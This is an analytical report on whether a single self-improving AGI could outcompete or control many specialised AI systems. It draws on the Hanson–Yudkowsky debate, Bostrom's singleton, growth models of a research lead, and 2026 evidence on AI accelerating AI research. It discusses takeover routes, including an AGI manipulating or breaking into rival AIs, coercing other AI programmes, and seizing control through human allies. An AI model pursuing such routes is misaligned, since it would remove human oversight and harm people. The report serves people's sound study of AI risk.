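# Can a single self-improving AGI outcompete or control a population of specialised AI systems?

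## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do, or learn to do, most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. A specialised system does one kind of task, such as playing chess or checking code for security flaws. Some arguments about catastrophic risk from AI depend on the claim that one AGI could improve itself until nothing else on Earth, including other AI systems, could resist it. The AGI would arrive in a world already full of other AI systems, although much of this thinking considers only humans as its opponents. Those systems would have different makers, owners and tasks, and some would be far better than any person at what they do. This report asks whether one AGI could outcompete or control that whole population of systems.

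The worry goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph. Good also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century, a forecast quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

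The date was wrong, but the argument didn't depend on it. A bigger gap is that Good compares his machine only with people. If several companies built such machines within months of one another, the intelligence explosion might make all of them more capable together. For one machine to leave the others behind, a single project must grow in a short time from a small share of the world's capability to more than the rest combined. Researchers call this a local takeoff, and Good's paragraph doesn't show that it would happen.

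Self-improvement covers any case where an AI system does the research or engineering that makes it, or its successor, more capable. With current technology, this looks more like the job of a researcher at an AI company than a program rewriting its own code overnight. The AI would think up a better training method, write the code and then wait months for the new model to finish training.

### Why one or many matters

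In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

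If an AI becomes a singleton, almost everything afterwards depends on its goals, and its developers get only one attempt at setting them. A more careful laboratory that finishes second achieves nothing, so every developer has a reason to hurry. Bostrom says a singleton puts all the eggs in one basket. A country that ruins its own economy today may lose ground to competitors, lose people to emigration, or copy what works in a neighbouring country. He points out that none of this could happen under a bad singleton, because it would have no competitors or neighbours.

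If no single AI can outcompete or control the others, people can survive mistakes in building one and use what they learn to build the next. Human societies survive fraudsters and murderers because everyone else outnumbers and restrains them, and a population of AI systems might restrain a rogue member in the same way. That works only if most of the other systems behave well and attacking isn't much easier than defending.

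A large population of AI systems would also carry risks. Nobody could ensure that every system had good aims, and competition might reduce the influence of those that did. An AI that spends part of its resources on human welfare grows more slowly than one that spends everything on growth, so over enough time the second kind would own most of the world, even if the first kind began with a majority. Aims could also change as systems learn from one another, and most changes would move them away from what people want. Bostrom adds that many independent powers, whether or not they are AIs, find it hard to stop an arms race among themselves, while a good singleton could stop one. In 2005 he thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

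The student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) favours having many AIs. Wu argues that an AI trying to exterminate people would probably face interference from rivals, because some of them would expect to gain less from the extermination than others would. This obstruction depends on rivalry rather than concern for people, so it would stop if harming people suited all the AIs about equally. In Wu's worst case, AI systems first enslave humans and then let them die out through neglect. The dissertation also defines multi-AI competition as a situation in which no system can destroy or control another, so its comparison assumes that takeover has already failed.

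Another reason a "no" to the question would not be reassuring is that an AI could do terrible damage without winning. It could launch an attack that wrecked civilisation and destroyed the AI itself, without ever becoming a singleton.

### Outcompeting and controlling

The AGI outcompetes the other systems if it does more or better work than they do, or grows faster, and it controls them if it decides what they do. Discussions of AI takeover often conflate the two, but one can happen without the other.

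An actor can outcompete everyone else without controlling them. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of how a project might turn a technical lead into power. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed roughly the case of a company whose AI makes it the most productive firm in the world. He thought such a firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources and get away with it. In that case the firm would have outcompeted everybody, but control would lie with a government that had outproduced nobody and used its army to take the firm's assets.

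One commenter in the discussion quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The commenter thought this requirement was too strict, since overpowering a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, might be enough. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output (ten trillion dollars), and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Even the easier goal would therefore require a very large increase in productivity if the team relied on growth to reach it.

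An AGI could also gain control by means other than growth. Another participant brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who took two empires with a few hundred men each. Others objected that the Spaniards had seized or killed the opposing leaders, brought diseases the locals had no immunity to, and gained many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AGI would have local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AGI advising one of them. The conquests are a loose analogy for software, but they show that a side backed by a much smaller economy can take control.

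A lead big enough to produce control is called a *decisive strategic advantage*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder may or may not use this capacity to form a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder could use it to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by military force.

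How big the lead must be is unclear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) casts doubt on the common idea of a threshold, a level of capability at which an AI can defeat everyone below it, including a rival one step behind. If development is fairly continuous, the advantage may come only from being far ahead, for example at level 30 while competitors are at level 15. Competitors who can steal the leader's model may never fall that far behind.

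The standard test case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945. It suggests that being first with an overwhelming weapon doesn't guarantee dominance, though people disagree about whether the United States could have dominated the world. One reader in KatjaGrace's discussion suspected that it could have if it had struck at once. Another argued that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would have survived losing a few cities as well. Wu agrees with the second reader that the American lead was too small.

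### What counts as one system

"A single AGI" might mean one running program, all the running copies of one model, or all the systems one developer operates. A current AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and each running copy is an *instance*. One model can run as millions of instances at once, each with its own user and instructions. A developer normally operates several models, along with many tuned versions and agents built from them.

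Which meaning fits depends on the question. For outcompeting, the fleet is probably the right unit, because the chips and the revenue belong to the developer. For control, it matters whether the parts act towards a common end. Suppose two companies each use the same model to negotiate a contract with the other. The two instances are opposed agents, because each works for its own client. If both quietly began to favour a shared third aim, they would effectively be one agent, even though the model's weights had not changed.

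Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, provided that there is one decision-making agency at the top. He also allows for a singleton that forms without conquest, when all sufficiently advanced parties come to hold the same basic values. Counting programs is therefore a poor way to tell a one-AI world from a many-AI world, since a million systems with one shared goal would count as a one-AI world.

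### Specialised by construction, specialised by use

Specialised systems also differ in how narrow they are. Some can't work outside their specialty, whatever instructions they are given. The chess engine Stockfish can only play chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of protein molecules, can't write a letter.

Most of what companies now sell as specialised AI is instead a general model that somebody has narrowed by training it further on one kind of work, giving it certain tools, or telling it what its job is. The software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is called a *harness*. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, therefore reports each coding score for a model and harness together. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 in the Codex harness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 77 in Claude Code. Both are general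 models, and both also appear in the company's ranking of general ability.

A model seems to keep much of its breadth even after further training in a specialty. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about 150 on this index, and Moonshot's slightly earlier general model, Kimi K2.6, scores about 151, with error ranges that overlap almost entirely. These scores suggest that the coding model isn't narrow in the way a chess engine is, though the comparison is rough because the result depends on which tests go into each score.

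The distinction between one general system and many specialists can be unclear. A hospital's records assistant and a bank's fraud checker may be the same model with different instructions, in which case they share its strengths and weaknesses. Some of the specialists may even be instances of the general system they are supposed to be competing with.

### The field in late 2026

No developer is far ahead in public tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places. In July, the top three models came from three different companies and were within three points of each other, on an older version of the index. The leader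 can also differ by subject. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found it ahead overall and in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Long leads have been rare. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, as of mid-2026, was a little over three months.

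Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail these companies' models. Epoch AI put them four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026, but that may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, where developers cannot see the questions in advance. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October to rely mostly on private test material, the gap to the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, although other parts of the index also changed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and a developer's best unreleased system could be further ahead.

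### The routes to dominance

The most direct route is for one system to improve faster than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this possibility in 2008, and it depends heavily on whether the leader's capability doubles in much less time than its followers need to catch up. A general system might also beat the specialists at their own tasks, but it would have to beat them in combination too, since the researcher Eric Drexler has argued that a collection of separate AI services could do what people expect of one AGI. It might gain influence by improving how other AIs reason, or build and command its own specialists, if it could keep them obedient. It would have to overcome any resistance from systems it did not build. It might also manipulate its rivals or break into them, and so use their capabilities for its own ends.

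## Can one system improve faster than everyone else combined?

Hanson has argued since 2008 that a single AI project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world by improving itself, and Yudkowsky has argued that one probably will. Both expect AI to speed up economic growth enormously, but they disagree about how much of that growth would happen inside one project. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a jump "on a timescale of weeks or hours", which would leave the AI far more intelligent than anything around it. This jump was nicknamed "foom" in the debate.

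### Hanson's case against a local takeoff

Hanson gave a short version of his argument in 2014, in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defines intelligence as average ability across many kinds of mental task. The human brain does these tasks well because evolution filled it with useful parts, which he calls modules, and software also works by combining modules. A system that performs well across a wide range of work probably needs thousands of good modules, and to become much better across that whole range it would need much better versions of all of them. Hanson doubts that a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce so many improvements.

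While one system improved itself, everyone else would be improving modules too. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for its next project and lets others build on the work. Bostrom drew a graph in which one AI's ability climbs past a flat line representing all of civilisation. Hanson pointed out that civilisation includes all the other software on sale, so the line would be flat only if that software hardly improved during the climb.

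Self-improvement alone doesn't change this. Better software makes it easier for every team that has it to write better software. If this feedback is about as strong outside the project as inside, the project and the rest of the world both grow faster, and the project's share of the total stays the same. The project could hide its discoveries so that nobody else could build on them, but then it would lose the revenue from selling them, which it needs to grow. Hanson asks what would let one small project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, and he finds no answer in Bostrom's book.

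Hanson's experience gives some reason to doubt that a better overall design would let one system improve faster than everyone else combined. In nine years of AI research, he never saw one reasonable design beat another by a huge margin, because getting many details right mattered more. He also doubts that there is much general theory of innovation for a project to discover, and he thinks most progress in software follows from cheaper hardware. He compares the idea of a local takeoff to a mistake someone in the year 1000 might make on hearing that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop and then threatening the town with it, whereas real industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

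The point about revenue looks weaker today. AI companies sell access to their models over the internet and keep their training methods secret, so a leader can collect the revenue without giving away the discovery. Customers can learn something from a model's answers, but much less than they would from its training code.

A reader of Hanson's essay objected that large gains sometimes come from using existing things in a new way. The shipping container reorganised world trade without any new kind of ship or truck, and an AI might find a similar rearrangement without improving thousands of modules. But other shipping lines could copy the container. Such an insight gives a lasting lead only if it is hard to copy, or if its owner can exploit it before anyone else works it out.

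### Yudkowsky's case for one

Yudkowsky thinks a few general insights could improve all of a mind's abilities together. His main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that evolution didn't have to work exponentially harder to get from early hominids to modern humans, since the later steps took roughly as long as the earlier ones. Humans then invented farming, science and computers, but could never use these inventions to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make comparable upgrades to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

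He calls the key quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes, which was that slow only because a small fraction of them were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, far too fast for anyone to react.

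An AI with the equivalent of *k* below 1 would gain less from each round of self-improvement than from the last, and would soon stall. With *k* slightly above 1, growth would continue, but each AI would gain far more from the rest of the world's research than from improving itself. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. With *k* well above 1, an AI could reinvest its gains quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

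High returns would not produce a local takeoff if the improvements spread. Yudkowsky argues that the spread of knowledge across borders keeps the leading economy from pulling further and further ahead of the others, even though knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. China was growing at about 8% a year when he wrote, compared with Australia's 3%, because it could easily import what other countries had already worked out. By contrast, early humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements spread to chimpanzees.

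An AI project could get far ahead in the same way if its improvements never reached its competitors, either because it kept them secret or because other AIs were too different to use them. A seven-day lead might then grow large enough for the project to shut its competitors down. If returns were high enough, secrecy would hardly matter. For example, if a simple trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, rivals would be unlikely to find it within those five seconds. Even Yudkowsky calls this extreme version implausible, but he leans towards a local takeoff because he expects large returns.

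Events since 2008 have favoured Hanson's view of how easily AI systems can share improvements. Yudkowsky expected different AIs to represent what they learned in different ways, so that an improvement to one would rarely fit another. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as car designs did, which would make sharing easier. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson was right on both counts. Most leading systems now use the same kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with text, speech and images. Engineers can also average the weights of two related models to get a working mixture.

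Hanson's view of computing power has also held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power, which a project can't easily hide or acquire quickly.

Hanson thought Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of facts and rules by hand, was promising. Yudkowsky was right to think it hopeless, as general learning methods have since far surpassed it. This counts against the strong form of Hanson's module argument, because one training method now produces ability at thousands of tasks without anybody building a module for each. But the method is widely known, and anyone with enough chips and skilled staff can use it.

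### AI research as one job among many

Christiano objects that AI research is one of many jobs AI might learn, and he sees no reason for AI to become superhuman at it first. He roughly guessed that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. Within AI research, it would take over some parts while people still added value in others, so progress would speed up over years.

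He also made the testable prediction that by the time AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and more likely about a trillion. Much of the world's talent and investment would already be going into AI. The first system able to run AI research by itself would therefore have competitors that were nearly as good and had plenty of money and hardware.

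Defenders of a sudden jump reply that some abilities appear together. The same evolved abilities that let humans do astrophysics also let them do biochemistry and the other sciences, most of which appeared within a few centuries. An AI that crossed a similar threshold might become good at AI research and many other things at the same time. Christiano asked which existing results in machine learning look like such a threshold. He noted that AI systems were learning to program with much the same tools and habits as human programmers, and were improving at programming at about the same time as at other work.

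A local takeoff could still happen if his objection is right, but it would be harder because strong competitors would already exist. How much harder depends on how much a small head start helps once AI does most of the research.

### What a head start is worth

A simple growth model helps here. Let *S* be a project's capability at AI research, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dS/dt = k·S^(1+a)

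The constant *k* (not Yudkowsky's *k*) sets the overall speed, and the exponent *a* describes how returns change as the project improves. We can then add a follower that obeys the same equation but runs a fixed time behind.

If *a* is zero, capability grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. The absolute gap between the leader and the follower grows, but the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. With a doubling time of one year and a lead of three months, the leader is always 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower.

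If *a* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows without limit. When *a* = 1, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. A leader that is three months ahead, and 21 months from the point where the equation gives it infinite capability, is 1.14 times as capable as its follower. The ratio rises to 1.33 after a year, 2 after 18 months and 4 after 20 months. No real project could follow this curve to its end, because it would run short of chips and electricity, but the early part shows how a small lead can compound.

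If *a* is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last and the ratio shrinks towards 1. With *a* = −½, capability grows with the square of time. A leader three months ahead is 1.56 times as capable as the follower when the follower has worked for a year, and only 1.10 times as capable when the follower has worked for five years.

The equation also assumes that each project improves only through its own capability. If every developer could use the best AI for its research, *k* would rise for all of them at the same time, and their ratios would stay the same however fast they improved. This is Hanson's point about feedback in mathematical form. A leader gains ground only if its AI speeds up its own research more than it speeds up its rivals' research. A company that uses its best model internally for some months before selling it has this advantage during those months.

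The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that to outpace its competitors, a leader needs a doubling time much shorter than its lead over the nearest one. Early writers on the intelligence explosion often assumed doublings in seconds or hours, because they expected an AI to think at the speed of a computer chip. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens, or word fragments, a second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A leader three months ahead might not finish training its successor before its competitor reached the same point. Improvements to a harness can come much faster because they need no retraining, but nobody knows how much they can add to a system's abilities.

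Nobody has measured *a* directly either. Millidge leans towards diminishing returns, partly because developers must multiply their computing power for each further fixed reduction in a model's prediction errors. Progress also stayed fairly steady while the field was rapidly adding researchers and chips, which suggests that steady progress needed growing effort. However, AI itself now supplies some of that effort, and it improves with each generation.

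### A leader with a tenth of the world's computing power

Suppose that a leader has 10% of the world's AI computing power and that everyone else, with the other 90%, is three months behind. Each side's output is its share of computing power multiplied by its efficiency, meaning how much it can do with each unit. If the followers' efficiency is 1, their combined output is 0.9. The leader's output then depends on how many times efficiency doubles in three months.

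| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's multiplier | Leader's output | Everyone else's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Half a month | 6 | 64 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

With a three-month lead, the leader falls slightly short of everyone else combined even if capability doubles every month. It passes them only if capability doubles more than log2(9), or about 3.17, times over the length of its lead. A three-month lead is therefore enough only if capability doubles in less than about 29 days. If doubling takes a year, the leader would need to be more than three years ahead.

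The leader's share of computing power matters a good deal. A leader with 25% needs only 1.58 doublings, while one with 1% needs 6.63. The example also treats the followers as one team, but rival companies repeat one another's work and wouldn't pool their chips, so their combined output would be lower. It also assumes that all the followers are equally far behind. If half of their computing power belonged to owners a year behind, monthly doubling would mean that half added almost nothing by comparison. The leader would then be ahead, 0.8 to about 0.45.

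Leaked ideas reduce the leader's advantage. Suppose staff change jobs, rivals study the leader's products, and within a month everyone can use whatever the leader has discovered. The lead can never exceed one month. With monthly doubling, the leader's multiplier falls from 8 to 2 and its output from 0.8 to 0.2. If half of each doubling leaks at once and the other half stays secret for three months, the lead is worth 1.5 doublings and the leader's output is about 0.28.

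Leaks matter much less if returns are increasing. In the example with *a* = 1, a leader with a tenth of the computing power passes everyone else about 11 days before its capability becomes infinite. If leaks cut its lead to one month, it still passes them about four days before that point. The model can't forecast those last two weeks, but the comparison shows why Yudkowsky could worry so little about leaks. If returns are large enough, any delay before advances leak is enough for the leader to pass everyone else, and its main obstacles are physical.

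### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

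The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other laboratories' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

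Some of the speed-up may be a single jump. The forum user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump would put a company further ahead without changing its doubling time. Only the faster progress afterwards would make a given lead worth more.

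To compare this with the example above, suppose that Anthropic's doubling time was 12 months before the speed-up and is six months now. If it were three months ahead with a tenth of the world's computing power, the speed-up would have raised its output from 0.12 to 0.14, against 0.9 for everyone else. Its doubling time would have to fall from six months to about one before it passed them. The 12-month figure is an assumption, because a benchmark index doesn't measure how much more research a system can do.

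More worryingly, faster AI progress could itself speed up further progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have multiplied research labour if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training uses that power. If only efficiency gains have sped up, efficiency must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding more efficient methods takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives a factor of four to nine. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra writes that naively extending this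 trend would bring superintelligence within a year.

The same calculation shows how computing power could hold a leader back. If progress depends equally on labour and experiments, a hundredfold increase in labour with no extra chips makes research only ten times as fast. To match a rival group with nine times its computing power, the leader needs about nine times the group's research labour. The limit is tighter if some of the work can't be automated. When half of a project's time goes on steps that AI cannot shorten, infinite speed at everything else only halves the total time. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

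OpenAI's data look more dramatic. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithmic form of this measure, on a test set of OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

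In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the steep fall than AI-driven research. The post argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then put two years of ordinary human research into one model in about March 2026. With the old problems solved and plenty of spare computing power, OpenAI could quickly train several larger models. On this account, the steep fall comes from OpenAI catching up on delayed progress, and it should level off once the backlog is gone.

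Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Two capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this might be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

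Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) says Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, and that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A few weeks later, in an interview covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed quickly or they relied on different standards for what counts as a speed-up.

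If several leading developers are speeding up together, as the later Google statement suggests, that is roughly what Hanson predicted. It isn't entirely reassuring, because a constant three-month lead contains more doublings when everyone's doubling time shrinks. On Anthropic's index, dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which makes three months' progress about 7 points, compared with about 4 at the earlier pace.

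### How far ahead is the leader?

Publicly visible leads in AI have been short in calendar time. Even a lead of about a year, as long as GPT-4's, would let a project with a tenth of the world's computing power improve faster than everyone else combined only if capability doubled in under about four months.

One rough measure of capability comes close to that. METR estimates how long a software task an AI can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. The newsletter Understanding AI gives figures of 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the following February, a doubling every three months. Being able to do a task twice as long doesn't make a system twice as productive at research, so this probably isn't the doubling time that the model needs. The lead can also change hands easily. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, came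 out in December, only two months before Opus 4.6, which could handle tasks twice as long.

The gap between companies may be larger than it appears from their released models. Mowshowitz observes that, judging by public models alone, Anthropic's progress could look like a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, and that only the internal models rule this out. Rivals also have internal models, so having them doesn't show that any one company is far ahead. But because these models are unreleased, outsiders would learn of a runaway lead late.

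The companies seem to think that rivals could use their ideas, since they keep some of them secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where it stood, but decided that shared safety standards mattered more. So the designs are similar enough for projects to use each other's ideas, as Hanson expected, but the leading projects withhold much of their research, which is one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff.

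Secrets might become easier to keep as AI does more of the work. Human employees can take what they know to a competitor, whereas Wu accepts Bostrom's point that the parts of an AI system would have no reason to betray the whole. Wu replies that competitors can make the same discovery independently, since they start from the same published science, and that a discovery takes time to turn into power. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, seven years after German chemists discovered nuclear fission. A rival that only wants to avoid domination can also aim lower than the leader, because it needs only a defence. How well that works depends on whether attack or defence is easier, and a leader whose AI does in a month what took physicists seven years would leave rivals little time to prepare.

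Falling costs help the followers as well. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company that reaches the leader's present level three months later pays about half what the leader pays now to run a model at that level. This makes it cheaper to stay close behind, but it doesn't help anyone overtake, because the leader's costs fall too.

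A leader could also use revenue from sales to buy a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose a company with 10% of the world's AI computing power increased it tenfold a year while everyone else's grew 3.5-fold. It would have 24% after one year and nearly half after two. The research lead it needed to pass the rest would fall from 3.17 doublings to 1.66 after the first year, and to almost nothing after the second. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing so fast, and a rival such as Google can buy chips with profits from other businesses.

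This combination of commercial growth and a modest research lead requires the least extreme doubling times of any way to pass everyone else in the model. It would also take years and be hard to hide. When METR reported its findings, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share offering in history (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently urged the whole industry to slow down. Competitors, customers and governments would have time to respond to such growth, which they would not have if one AI improved itself past them in a few weeks.

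## Do general systems beat specialised ones at their own tasks?

A general system could displace specialised ones without outgrowing the rest of the world, by outperforming them at one task after another until nobody had a reason to keep them. Whether it can do this depends partly on what a system gains or loses by learning many tasks at once.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that general systems lose to specialised ones at their own tasks. Every system has limited computing power and room in its weights, so a system that uses all of this for one task should do that task better than a system that spreads the same amount over a hundred. If the number of tasks grew without limit, the share left for each would shrink towards zero. In their example, an AI that has to fold both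 proteins and laundry is unlikely to fold proteins as well as one that only folds proteins.

Another argument for specialised systems relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which proves that no single learning method works best for every problem. A method succeeds by assuming something about the problem, and an assumption that helps with one problem hurts with another. The theorem supports the argument less than it seems to, because it covers every problem that anyone could write down, and nearly all of those have no pattern and no use. The tasks people pay for have a lot in common, so one method could be best at all of them without contradicting the theorem.

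A more practical difficulty is that tasks can interfere with each other. Training adjusts the same parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) for every task, and an adjustment that improves performance on one may worsen it on another, which researchers call negative transfer. *Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu et al., 2026) describes how Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to prevent this in a model with a trillion parameters, which had to learn from both everyday text and scientific data. The developers rewrote tables of chemical data as ordinary sentences and put different standing instructions in front of the two kinds of data so that the model would keep them apart.

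Intern-S1-Pro is also divided internally into many small networks, called experts. It uses only a few of them on each piece of text, so about 22 billion of its trillion parameters are active at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues take this kind of design as an admission that specialisation works. But the design also gives one general system the benefits of specialisation, because the specialists are inside it.

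They disagree with believers in AGI less than the title of their paper suggests. They reject the idea that a general system would be equally good at everything without specialising first. But they want the field to build a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, which most people would call an AGI, and to measure progress by how fast it learns.

### The case for generalists

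Training one general system on many tasks can take less effort than training a specialist for each, because the tasks overlap. Suppose that each of 100 tasks takes one unit of training effort to learn alone, and that 90% of this effort goes on skills every task requires, such as reading and basic reasoning. Training 100 separate specialists takes 100 units. A general system learns the shared skills once, for 0.9 units, and then the rest of each task for 0.1 units, for a total of 10.9 units. If the tasks didn't overlap, the general system would also need 100 units.

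Someone who needs only one of these tasks would still spend 1 unit on a specialist and 10.9 on the general system. The general system saves resources only for a developer with many kinds of customer. But anyone who can start from an existing general model spends only the last 0.1 units, which helps explain why most companies now make their specialists this way.

Overlap makes a general system cheaper, but it could still be slightly worse at each task. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves that under certain conditions it need not be. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and the right prediction depends on what situation the text describes. The model may treat two different situations as if they were the same. Dalla Riva splits the error of the best possible predictor into two parts:

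error = uncertainty that no model could remove + penalty for merging situations

The penalty is zero exactly when the model never merges two situations that its training texts would continue differently.

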